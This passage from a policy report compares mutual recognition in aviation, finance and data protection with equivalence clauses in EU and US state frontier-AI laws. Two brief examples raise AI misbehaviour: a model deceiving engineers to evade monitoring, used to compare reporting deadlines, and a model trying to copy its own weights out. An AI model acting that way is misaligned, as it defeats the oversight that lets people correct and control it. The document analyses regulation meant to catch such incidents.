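| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management process | Published 2023; certification available | No |
| EN 18286 | Management process | Harmonised standard since October 2026 | No; for high-risk systems |
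| The Code, Safety and Security chapter | Management process and some safeguards | In use; voluntary | Yes |
| INCITS 594202x | Management of frontier risks | Project began June 2026 | Yes |
| AI Security Institute's best-practice plan | Technical practices | Published October 2026; no formal standard | Yes |

None of the finished documents sets a common capability threshold. The Code is the closest in subject, but it leaves signatories to define their own risk levels.

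### Whether formal standards are too slow

A European standard takes six years to develop on average. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed changes that it expects to reduce this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years. Developers replace frontier models every few months, so a test written for one model might become official only after several of its successors had also been replaced. By then, every new model might get nearly full marks, and the test could no longer distinguish the more dangerous ones.

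Part of the delay has a technical cause that more meetings would not remove. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. But a frontier model can give two different answers to the same question, and its score depends heavily on elicitation. Bisconti and Galisai suggest judging a test by whether the measured property stays stable when laboratories vary the conditions in a controlled way. Laboratories would report how much results varied between runs and give safety scores with a margin of error. Two laboratories could then agree that a model succeeds at 30% to 36% of a set of hacking tasks, even if it solves a different subset each time.

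After interviewing 50 experts, Roberts and Ziosi concluded that traditional standards bodies should handle well-established problems and work with faster organisations on new technical ones. Their case study was bias in language models, a relatively mature field, so their conclusion does not necessarily apply to catastrophic risks. But practice is less settled for risks such as loss of control, which seems to strengthen the argument for leaving the details to a faster body.

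A standard can be split into a base document, which holds the general method, and a shorter profile, which holds the parts that change. Bisconti and Galisai propose this for sectors such as medicine and transport. For frontier AI, the base might require testers to use unpublished questions, give the model suitable tools and report their uncertainty. The profile would contain the current year's tasks and could change every year without anyone reopening the base. This would save less time in the EU if each new profile needed its own vote and reference in the Official Journal. The Commission's October proposal might help by allowing wider use of outside specifications and interim results, but Parliament and the member states have not yet approved it.

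A code of practice is quicker to write than a technical standard. The EU's Code took about ten months to draft, from autumn 2024 to July 2025. The drafters worked faster partly because they let developers choose many of the details, including thresholds. A regulator would need those details to compare companies.

Revising a test often keeps it relevant but makes its results harder to compare over time. If one model scores 30% on the 2026 edition and its successor scores 30% on a harder 2027 edition, the successor may well be more capable. Testers can deal with this by running some older models on each new edition, if developers keep those models available.

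The slowness of setting formal standards is therefore a good reason to keep particular test questions and scores out of them. It is a weaker objection to standardising definitions, the division of responsibilities or how testers report uncertainty, because these should change less from one model to the next.

### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It asked the European Commission to publish the affiliations of experts on the JTC 21 committee and to make consultants disclose their clients. The Commission replied that it does not hold this information. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about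 one another's affiliations.

In its defence, the Commission cited a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants responded, and cautions that the respondents may not be representative. If all 49 non-respondents worked for industry, the non-industry share could be as low as 38%. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, since a company can pay an engineer to work on drafts for months, while a charity's expert may attend only occasional meetings.

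Other interests have had some influence. A small-business organisation chairs the working group responsible for the quality-management and risk-management standards. The consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year from the EU, which has to cover all its standards work. In response to the complaint, the Ombudswoman asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to ensure more openness from the standards bodies, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

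Standards for frontier models are probably more exposed to this problem, because so few companies have built such models. INCITS has invited outsiders to take part in its project, but the project's prominent backers include the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Excluding developers would make the standard worse, because their engineers know how these models fail and which tests are practical, but developers also have an interest in tests that their own models pass.

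How much harm industry influence could do depends on what the standard covers. If companies write a weak hacking test, an independent laboratory with access to the models can expose it by running a harder one. No experiment would show that companies had chosen the wrong threshold, because how much risk the public should bear is not a technical question. A legislature worried about industry influence could ask a standards body for the test method and set the threshold itself.

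## What aviation, finance and data protection show

Aviation, finance and data protection all combine common standards with decisions that another country's system is good enough. Each has also had a failure serious enough to make regulators or judges reconsider how much they trusted a foreign authority.

### Aviation: one country certifies and others check

Countries have shared minimum safety standards for aircraft since the Chicago Convention of 1944. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, writes the standards and audits how well governments enforce them. A country must recognise another's airworthiness certificates if they were issued under rules that meet these standards, and it must notify ICAO where its own rules differ from them.

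The country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft issues a type certificate to confirm that the design is safe; ICAO does not approve aircraft. Other countries usually validate the certificate, but they can refuse it or ask for more data, according to Telegraph India's *Trump threatens 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft*.

The United States and the EU went further in the *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community*, which took effect in May 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept each other's findings that a design complies with the relevant rules, but under Article 4 they generally do not accept each other's rules. An FAA engineer can check a Boeing part against a European requirement, and EASA can rely on the result. The two sides do treat their systems for delegating checks, including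 to manufacturers' own staff, as equivalent.

The agreement gives each agency several ways to check whether its trust is justified. They can take part in each other's internal quality inspections, request accident data, and get help with access to companies across the Atlantic. Each side still sets its own level of protection and can act immediately against a danger, as long as it informs the other within 15 days. If they cannot settle a dispute over findings, either can stop accepting those findings on 30 days' notice, although earlier approvals stay valid. Inspections of national authorities began during the negotiations, according to the European Commission (2007).

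Aviation law also uses equivalence within a single country. The FAA can certify a design that departs from a requirement if other features compensate and provide an "equivalent level of safety". For example, a rule might require a warning light in a certain place, and a manufacturer might show in simulator trials that pilots notice a message on the main display just as quickly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, describes findings of equivalent safety as typical of projects like the MAX. A regulator can make these findings much more easily than it can judge a whole foreign regime, because it knows the purpose of its own requirement and can look at test data on one feature.

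### What the 737 MAX did to European trust

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines made it handle differently from earlier 737s. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor and pushed the nose down repeatedly when that sensor malfunctioned. Two aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

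The FAA and EASA had both approved the aircraft in March 2017. EASA had concentrated on the features it knew were new, such as the engines, cockpit displays and electronically controlled wing spoilers. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), it had not received adequate notice that MCAS was new or critical.

The FAA did not know enough about MCAS either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing staff, some of whom reportedly worked under undue pressure. MCAS became much more aggressive during development, but Boeing did not consistently update the safety assessments. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft of the pilots' operating manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of the system. By relying on the FAA, EASA was in effect relying on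 Boeing.

The review also questioned whether regulators should focus so heavily on compliance. As aircraft systems become more complex, they can interact in ways that no rule anticipates, so an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe.

EASA grounded the MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did, and spent more than 20 months on its own assessment. The assessment irked Boeing and some American officials, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX to Fly Again in Europe, Angering Some Crash Relatives* (2021), but it was useful. In some simulator tests, EASA's pilots got different results from those in Boeing's documents. The flight control review found that a fault in one bundle of wires could also move the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. EASA also banned the MAX from certain high-precision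 navigation procedures, because Boeing had not properly tested the relevant sensor failures and EASA's own tests did not fully support allowing the procedures.

According to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), Patrick Ky, then head of EASA, told the European Parliament that the 2011 agreement had led to less and less European involvement in projects the FAA approved. He said EASA would now act more independently.

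The two sides nevertheless kept the agreement, probably because it lets each agency decide how much to recheck. By June 2026, officials on both sides described relations as much better, and the agencies were working on a data-sharing agreement (Shepardson, *US, Europe near approval of Boeing 737 MAX 7, 10 airplanes*). The FAA has also changed its approach. When it certified the MAX 7 in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other critical areas (FAA, 2026). It certified the larger MAX 10 in October, nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled it (KJZZ, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026). Closer checking caused only part of the delay, since both models also had an engine de-icing problem.

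### Finance: common ratios, uneven adoption

A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In 1988, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Under this weighting, a safe government bond might count for nothing and a business loan for its full value. The committee tightened the definition of capital and added requirements after the 2008 financial crisis. Countries may demand more than these minimums, and the committee cannot force countries to adopt them.

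Since 2012, the committee has used peer reviews to pressure its members. Experts from other countries compare a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel standards and publish a grade. In 2014, they graded the United States "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant", partly because EU law exempted banks from holding capital against certain losses on derivatives. The EU kept the exemption. Adoption has also been slow. The last part of the post-crisis package was due in January 2023, but the EU began to apply most of it only in January 2025, when the United States still had no final rule.

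Even banks that use the same standard can get different results. In 2013, the Basel Committee published an exercise in which 32 large banking groups used their own models to assess the same hypothetical loans. The outliers' results differed enough to move a 10% capital ratio up or down by as much as two percentage points. A high capital ratio also does not guarantee safety. Credit Suisse reported a core capital ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022, far above the Basel minimum, but needed an emergency takeover in March 2023 after customers withdrew their money.

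After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on broad goals for regulating derivatives but wrote different rules. American regulators let some foreign firms follow their home rules instead of American ones, an arrangement called substituted compliance. In December 2013, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) accepted parts of the regimes of Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. It compared particular categories of duties, such as risk management and record-keeping, so a country could qualify in one and fail in another. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates a smaller part of this market, requires an information-sharing agreement with the foreign regulator, and firms must be able to give its inspectors access to their books.

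Comparing outcomes was hard even when they could be measured in dollars. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers and collect a deposit, called margin, in case one of them defaults. European rules based margin on the assumption that a clearing house would need two days to close out a defaulter's positions, while American rules were based on one day. But American clearing houses had to collect margin for each client separately, while European ones could offset one client's positions against another's. The mix of clients therefore determined which method collected more money. The EU and the CFTC took about three years to reach a compromise, in February 2016. The EU accepted the American method for clients' positions but wanted two days' margin on the clearing members' own positions.

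The EU also makes its own equivalence decisions in finance and can withdraw them. In July 2019, it repealed decisions on credit-rating agencies for the first time, affecting Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore. The EU had strengthened its own rules in 2013, and these countries had not matched the changes. A month earlier, the EU had let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges expire during a dispute over a wider treaty with Switzerland, without finding that Swiss supervision had deteriorated.

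The Berne Financial Services Agreement between Britain and Switzerland, in force since 1 January 2026, is meant to make recognition more predictable. Under the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2026), each country considers that the other's laws and supervision "achieve equivalent outcomes" for financial stability, market integrity and the protection of investors and consumers. The agreement covers wholesale and sophisticated clients, and firms must be authorised at home and listed on a register, according to the FCA's *Berne Financial Services Agreement for UK and Swiss firms*. British insurers, for example, can sell some wholesale insurance in Switzerland without authorisation from Swiss supervisors.

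Either country may change its laws, but it must notify the other of a relevant proposal by the time public consultation begins. Recognition continues after the change unless the other country withdraws it. To withdraw recognition, that country must give reasons, consult for up to 90 days, and then wait at least another 90 days before recognition ends. In an emergency, it can act without warning to protect investors or financial stability.

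The treaty names outcomes but attaches no numbers to them, so recognition still depends on how officials judge each other's laws and supervision. It is also too new to show whether its long withdrawal process would survive a crisis.

### Data protection: an agreement about companies, a dispute about governments

EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to most countries outside Europe. The Commission can lift these restrictions with an adequacy decision, which finds that a country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's (Bird & Bird, *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*). The EU Court of Justice set this test in 2015. Foreign law can protect people by different means, but the protection has to be effective in practice.

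The first EU-US arrangement, Safe Harbour, began in 2000. American companies declared that they followed a list of privacy principles, and the US Federal Trade Commission could act against those that broke them. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about American surveillance. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained that American agencies could access data that Facebook had transferred from Ireland.

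In Schrems I (2015), the Court annulled the Commission's decision. The privacy principles bound companies but not the American government, whose security demands took priority over them. Europeans had no legal remedy to access their data or have it corrected or erased. The Commission had also failed to establish that American law provided adequate protection.

The replacement, Privacy Shield, added an ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle complaints about surveillance. The Court annulled Privacy Shield too, in its 2020 Schrems II judgment. It found that American law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent and could not bind the intelligence agencies. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes both annulments to American surveillance practices that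 failed to meet EU standards for privacy and redress.

Both times, the two sides had agreed on how companies should behave, but the Court objected to what the American government could do. The Commission had relied largely on published law and official assurances, and it had no right to inspect an American intelligence agency. Much of the evidence that undermined Safe Harbour came from a leak.

The present arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. Before the Commission approved it, the United States promised to limit surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and created a review court whose decisions bind its intelligence agencies. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision, but the court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025, as EU Law Analysis (2025) reports. He appealed to the Court of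 Justice in October, according to EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025). The framework stays in force unless the Court of Justice annuls it.

According to the National Law Review, the General Court appears to have assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, when the Commission adopted its decision. The Trump administration has since removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, one of the bodies the Commission had relied on to oversee surveillance, and the board lost its quorum in January 2025. The Commission must monitor such changes and can suspend the framework, but it took a private citizen's complaint to end each of the earlier arrangements.

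### Which of these conditions frontier AI has

| Condition | Aviation | Finance | Data protection | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared measurement | Common minimum standards, agreed certification procedures | Common capital ratios, though banks' models differ | Principles for companies, no measure of surveillance | No common test or capability threshold |
| Inspection rights | Access to companies and to the other agency's quality checks | Vary by scheme | None over foreign intelligence agencies | The AI Office can evaluate models on its own market; elsewhere access is mostly voluntary |
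| Information exchange | Accident data on request | Supervisors share documents and give notice of rule changes | Official reviews, but much of the subject is secret | No general duty on regulators to share findings |
| Way to withdraw | 30 days' notice, or at once if there is danger | About six months under the Berne agreement, or at once in an emergency | Suspension by the Commission or annulment by a court | Untested |
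| Accident record | Crashes per million flights | Bank failures and losses | Leaks and complaints | Few incidents, which regimes count differently |
| Stable technology | Designs last for decades | Products change, but the ratios carry over | Surveillance law and oversight can change | New models every few months |

The US-EU aviation agreement also depends on official findings that each side can accept, which frontier AI lacks. The FAA certifies that a design complies with a rule before airlines can use it. No American or European regulator has to approve a frontier model before release, so even a foreign regulator that fully trusted the American and European authorities would have no official judgement about the model to rely on.

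A shared test would help, but the Basel exercise suggests it would not be enough if each developer chose its own prompts and tools. Regulators could copy the committee's method by giving several teams the same model and publishing how much their scores differ. This would show whether two countries' results differed by more than two teams' results usually do.

Inspection and information exchange would be harder to arrange for AI. Test results on biological weapons or cyberattacks can be dangerous to share, and the Berne agreement lets each country withhold information for reasons of essential security. An AI agreement with the same exception might exclude much of the evidence regulators most need. Data protection had a similar problem, because outsiders could not inspect the surveillance that mattered most.

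The MAX case also shows that a right to ask for information is of limited use to a regulator that does not know what to ask. EASA could have requested more on MCAS, but it had no particular reason to. The Berne agreement is better in this respect because it requires supervisors to try to volunteer information likely to help each other. An AI agreement could include a similar duty to report any change to a model or its safeguards that might affect an earlier test result.

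Withdrawal must be fast enough to address danger, but the power to withdraw can also be used as leverage. In January 2026, President Trump said that the United States was decertifying Canadian-made aircraft until Canada certified several Gulfstream jets. In September, during a wider trade dispute, he threatened to bar the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier from the American market, according to Xinhua's *Trump threatens to bar Canada's Bombardier jets from U.S. market* (2026). The FAA appears to have legal authority to revoke certificates only for safety reasons, according to Telegraph India. An AI agreement could likewise allow withdrawal only for safety reasons and require a published reason.

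The Berne agreement's notice period of about six months would be too long for frontier AI, because a developer might replace the model before recognition ended. Immediate suspension would work for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not for one whose weights people have already downloaded, because nobody can withdraw those copies. Regulators therefore need more evidence before they recognise safety tests for open-weight models.

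Accident records would take longest to build. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Suppose a new type of aircraft is as safe as the average and makes 500,000 flights. At one crash per 2.5 million flights, the expected number of crashes is 0.2, and the chance of two or more is under 2%. Regulators can therefore suspect a serious problem after two crashes, even before they know the cause.

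Frontier AI has no agreed unit of use comparable to a flight. Regulators could count requests to a model or the hours its agents work, but a request for a recipe carries much less risk than a week of unsupervised programming. They would need both incident reports that use common definitions and figures on how much people use each model for different kinds of task.

Aircraft are also easier to certify because their designs change slowly. Regulators first approved the 737 in 1967, and they later let Boeing keep some of the old requirements for parts of the MAX that the new design did not affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this approach handled individual changes well but did not adequately address their combined effects. Unaffected parts are hard to identify in a frontier model, because further training can change behaviour that developers did not mean to change. A regulator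 should therefore accept a foreign test only for the exact version and safeguards that the testers examined, and ask for at least some new testing when either changes.

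## Where frontier AI laws already accept equivalent compliance

Several AI laws let a developer meet a duty by following something other than the rule itself, such as a code of practice, a federal regulation or the developer's own method, though frontier AI has no agreement like the one between the American and European aviation agencies. Most of the clauses allowing these alternatives are short, and small differences in their wording determine how much a developer gains from them.

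### Three routes through the EU AI Act

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act sets out the safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and Article 55(2) gives developers three ways to show that they comply. They may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists, or follow the standard once there is one. A developer that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Article 53(4) offers the same choice for the documentation and copyright duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely.

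Only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) attributes the presumption to the Code, but Article 55(2) merely lets developers use the Code to demonstrate compliance. In a dispute, the Commission would have to show that a developer who had followed a harmonised standard had broken the law anyway. A signatory of the Code would have good evidence of compliance but would not have this protection.

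Developers may use the Code "until a harmonised standard is published", but the Act does not specify what happens if the first standard covers only one duty, such as security. The sensible reading is that developers could still rely on the Code for their other duties.

Signing the Code makes the developer's position more predictable. The Commission found on 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. A company can leave out a chapter, but it then loses the benefit of signing for that chapter, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

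In return, signatories must do a good deal of work by fixed deadlines. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the main ones. A developer must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the threshold, and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. It must also get an unredacted copy to the AI Office within five business days and keep detailed records of its risk management for at least ten years.

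A developer that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did, avoids these commitments but faces more questions. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen (2026) in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, the Commission says it expects a non-signatory to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code. The AI Office may also ask it more often for information and for access to test its models, because it will know less about how the company works.

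Even companies that refused the voluntary Code are therefore now measured against it. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, from interface, describes the Code as a guide to how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. But the legal test is still Article 55, so a developer that omits one of the Code's measures has not broken the Act if it adequately addresses the same risk in another way.

Article 55(2) does not provide for a certificate or set a deadline for the Commission's assessment. A non-signatory could submit its gap analysis and hear nothing for a year, until an investigation reveals that the AI Office considers one of its measures inadequate.

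### Using a Californian framework in Brussels

Suppose the San Francisco company in the earlier example had not signed the Code and wanted to use its Californian framework as an alternative means of compliance. Article 55(2) does not prohibit it from submitting documents written for another regulator. The framework would already describe the company's thresholds, safeguards, security and incident response, which would make much of the gap analysis easy.

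Filling the gaps between SB 53 and the Code would take more work. SB 53 does not require the company to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, or to assess harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four main risks. The Code also expects signatories to protect model weights against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out, while SB 53 lets the company decide which attackers to defend against. Before releasing a model, a signatory also has to argue to the AI Office that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Californian framework would not contain that argument.

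The Californian framework would probably go beyond what the EU requires on risks from a developer's internal use of its models. SB 53 covers these risks, whereas the AI Act, according to AI Frontiers, regulates only models placed on the EU market. Each law has requirements the other lacks, so the AI Office would have to check the framework duty by duty. Its conclusion would apply to this company's measures and would not establish that Californian law is equivalent to the AI Act, so another company with a less thorough Californian framework could fail.

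### Different methods within the Code

Signatories also set their own risk tiers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, though the tiers must be measurable and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. They can estimate risk as a probability, as a score or in words. The Code lists many acceptable kinds of evaluation, including question sets, simulations, attacks by expert testers, and studies of how much a model improves people's performance at a task. The AI Office could therefore accept a numerical estimate from one signatory and a written judgement from another without knowing which model was safer.

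Signatories go further in the preamble to the safety chapter, agreeing that a more efficient method should count as an advance in the state of the art if a developer can demonstrate that it provides equal or better safety. Like the FAA's findings of an "equivalent level of safety", this compares one method with another for the same purpose. But the preamble doesn't bind the AI Office, and the developer would still need evidence that its method works as well.

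### When a method must be "at least equivalent"

Article 41 of the AI Act refers to equivalence more directly. It allows the Commission to write its own technical requirements, called common specifications, if it has asked for a harmonised standard and the standards bodies refuse, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate one. JD Supra's *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union’s AI Act* sets out these conditions. Following either a common specification or a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity.

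Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, a developer can depart from a common specification if it justifies that its own solution meets the Act's duties to a level "at least equivalent" to the specification. This test is stricter than the one in Article 55(2), which requires only that the developer's means of compliance be adequate.

For example, a common specification might require developers to detect 95% of attempts to copy model weights out of the company's network (an invented figure). A developer that detected 90% might have argued under Article 55(2) that this was adequate. Under Article 41, it would have to reach 95% or prove that another measure made up the difference, such as storing the weights in pieces so that a single successful theft was useless. A published figure would also help developers, because they would know what they had to match.

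A member state that thinks the specification does not fully meet the Act's duties can send the Commission a detailed explanation, and the Commission may amend the specification. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard covering the same duties, it must repeal the specification or the relevant parts.

None of this applies to frontier models yet, because the Commission probably has to request a standard before it can write a common specification for them.

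### How American states would accept a federal rule

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois each include a clause that anticipates a federal rule on frontier AI. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes the same three steps in each: a state agency designates a federal rule, a developer declares that it will follow that rule, and complying with it then counts as complying with the state law.

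California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Under the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, the federal text must set requirements for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require that reports be sent to California.

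The developer then tells the office that it intends to use the federal rule. From that point, the state treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it follows the federal rule, and any failure to follow that rule violates state law. The developer can withdraw its declaration later. If the federal rule stops meeting the conditions, the office must revoke the designation.

Because guidance documents qualify, a developer that opts into non-binding federal guidance could become legally bound by it. Suppose CAISI published voluntary guidance that developers should report incidents within ten days, and California designated it. A developer that chose to comply through the guidance but reported on day twelve would break California law and could be fined up to $1 million, even though no federal agency could punish it. California's Attorney General and courts would also be enforcing and interpreting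 a text that federal officials had written for another purpose.

New York's clause is nearly identical, but developers that use a federal rule must also send the state copies of their federal incident reports when they file them (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). This saves developers slightly less work, but New York does not depend on a federal agency to forward the reports. In both states, the clause covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to publish its framework and send the state its summaries of risks from internal use.

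The Illinois General Assembly went much further in *Public Act 104-0538*, under which a developer that follows a designated federal rule counts as complying with the whole Act, including the duties on frameworks and audits. The conditions are correspondingly stricter. The federal rule must match Illinois on incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, and require independent audits at least as demanding as the state's.

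| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency that designates | Office of Emergency Services (may designate) | Office in the Department of Financial Services (may designate) | State emergency agency, with the Attorney General (must designate) |
| What the federal rule must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, approach to catastrophic risk, and audits |
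| State duties it can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act |
| Copies of federal reports to the state | No | Yes, at the same time | No |
| If the federal rule no longer qualifies | Office must revoke the designation | Office must revoke the designation | Agency must update its guidance |

A federal law must meet all of Illinois's conditions to qualify, so a law that dealt only with incident reports could not qualify even for incident reports. California and New York could both accept that law. Because the Illinois Act refers to "one or more" federal texts, the state agency might try to combine a reporting law with a separate auditing law, but the more natural reading is that each text must meet every condition.

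The wording on what a developer gains is looser. In the EU, a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the duties it covers. In Illinois, a developer counts as complying with "this Act" to the extent that it follows the federal rule. Taken literally, this wording means that a developer that fully followed the federal rule would also satisfy state duties that the rule doesn't cover, such as filing a disclosure statement or protecting whistleblowers. A court might well reject this reading, but the agency could prevent the dispute by stating in its designation which duties each federal text replaces.

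None of the three states appears to have designated a federal rule by December 2026. They have little to designate, since Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. The New York and Illinois statutes also do not start to apply until January. The Illinois agency must designate at least one federal text, although probably none qualifies.

New York and Illinois each have a much narrower equivalence clause that doesn't depend on any federal law. Both states accept a transparency report as part of a larger document, such as the system card developers usually publish with a new model. A developer can therefore write one document for several readers, as long as it contains everything each state requires.

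### What the bills in Congress would change

The state clauses would become useful if Congress created federal duties and left the state laws standing, but much less so if it overrode those laws. The FRONTIER Act could lead to either result, depending on whether Congress adopts the original version or one sponsor's later proposal to keep more protective state laws.

Under the later proposal, a state agency would still have to decide whether the federal duties were close enough to its own. If the federal duties were weaker, the agency could refuse to designate them, and developers would have to comply with both sets. States would keep real control, but developers would get less relief than the word "interoperability" suggests.

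Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, addresses the hardest part of the Illinois test to meet, the audit requirement. The bipartisan discussion draft would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). A licence alone would not satisfy Illinois, which requires a yearly audit, bars financial ties between auditor and developer, and prohibits payment that depends on the audit's result. The agency would have to check whether the federal scheme was at least as strict on each point.

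Congress could also pass a law that doesn't mention the states. Courts can still strike down a state law that conflicts with the federal one, which lawyers call implied preemption. Morrison Foerster argues that the equivalence clauses make this less likely because they let state officials remove the overlap themselves. That seems right where the state has designated the federal rule. If the state has refused to do so, the clause doesn't reduce the conflict, and a developer could cite the refusal as proof of it.

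### Can 15 days be equivalent to 72 hours?

If Congress copied California and gave developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, New York's office would have to decide whether that is substantially equivalent to its own 72-hour deadline.

On Monday 1 March 2027, a developer's engineers find clear evidence that a model has been deceiving them to get around their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Nobody is in immediate danger. New York's reporting deadline is Thursday 4 March and the federal deadline is 16 March, so the state could receive the report twelve days later under the federal deadline.

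The delay would hardly matter for some purposes. New York's office has to publish yearly incident statistics from 2028, and a report that arrives on 16 March is as useful for those as one that arrives on 4 March. But the New York State Senate's text also gives a more urgent purpose, to inform authorities promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks". A model that evades monitoring on 1 March may still be doing so on 10 March, and other developers' models may have the same problem.

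The value of those twelve days depends on what officials can do with them. The RAISE Act does not expressly let New York's office make a developer stop using a model, but the office can pass the report to other government bodies that might be able to act. New York and California both require disclosure within 24 hours when death or serious injury is imminent, so a federal rule without a similar deadline would more clearly fail to be equivalent.

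New York requires the first report to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use, and the developer can amend the report later. The time needed to investigate therefore does little to justify a longer deadline. Evidence that most companies report within three days anyway wouldn't justify one either, because the office has to compare what the two rules require, and the federal rule would let a company wait until day 15.

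On the ordinary meaning of the words, a 15-day reporting rule is not substantially equivalent to a 72-hour one. California could, however, accept a federal 72-hour rule as stricter than its own, provided the federal rule covered the same incidents. A single federal rule could therefore satisfy all three states on reporting only if Congress set the deadline at 72 hours or less. If Congress thought this too short for a full account, it could require a brief notice within 72 hours and the full report by day 15.

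The laws' reporting deadlines depend on when the clock starts as well as on the number of hours allowed. California counts from discovery. New York counts from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. Illinois counts only from reasonable belief. Suppose engineers reasonably believe on day 0 that an incident has occurred but confirm it only on day 20. A rule allowing 72 hours after confirmation would require a report by day 23, eight days later than a rule allowing 15 days after reasonable belief.

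The EU's Code is even harder to rank against New York's law. Kodama and Chen list its reporting deadlines as two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories must then submit an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code has a shorter deadline than New York's law for infrastructure disruption and requires more follow-up reporting, but its deadline for deaths is much longer. New York's clause does not specify whether a federal rule with a similar mix could qualify. A cautious office would probably require the federal rule to match New York's law on every point.

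### Substitutes from abroad

New York could not designate the Code in any case, because all three state clauses cover only federal texts. They do not cover other states' laws either, so a developer that has reported an incident to New York within 72 hours still has to report it separately to California, even though California allows 15 days and the two states define an incident in nearly the same words.

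State law could recognize foreign rules indirectly. If a federal agency issued guidance based on the Code or an international standard, a state could designate that guidance, and a developer could then satisfy state law with work it had already done to comply with EU rules. But the agency would have to want to adopt the foreign approach, and nothing in the state clauses encourages it to.

The EU provisions are more open to foreign material, but they do not recognise foreign law. A developer can submit tests and documents from another country as evidence under Article 55(2). Signatories to the Code also commit to considering, when they identify risks, any guidance formally endorsed by the Network, the group of government AI institutes. In each case, the AI Office decides whether the developer has met its European duties. It does not have to consider whether another country's regulator has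 already approved the same work, and no article in this part of the Act makes that approval count towards compliance.

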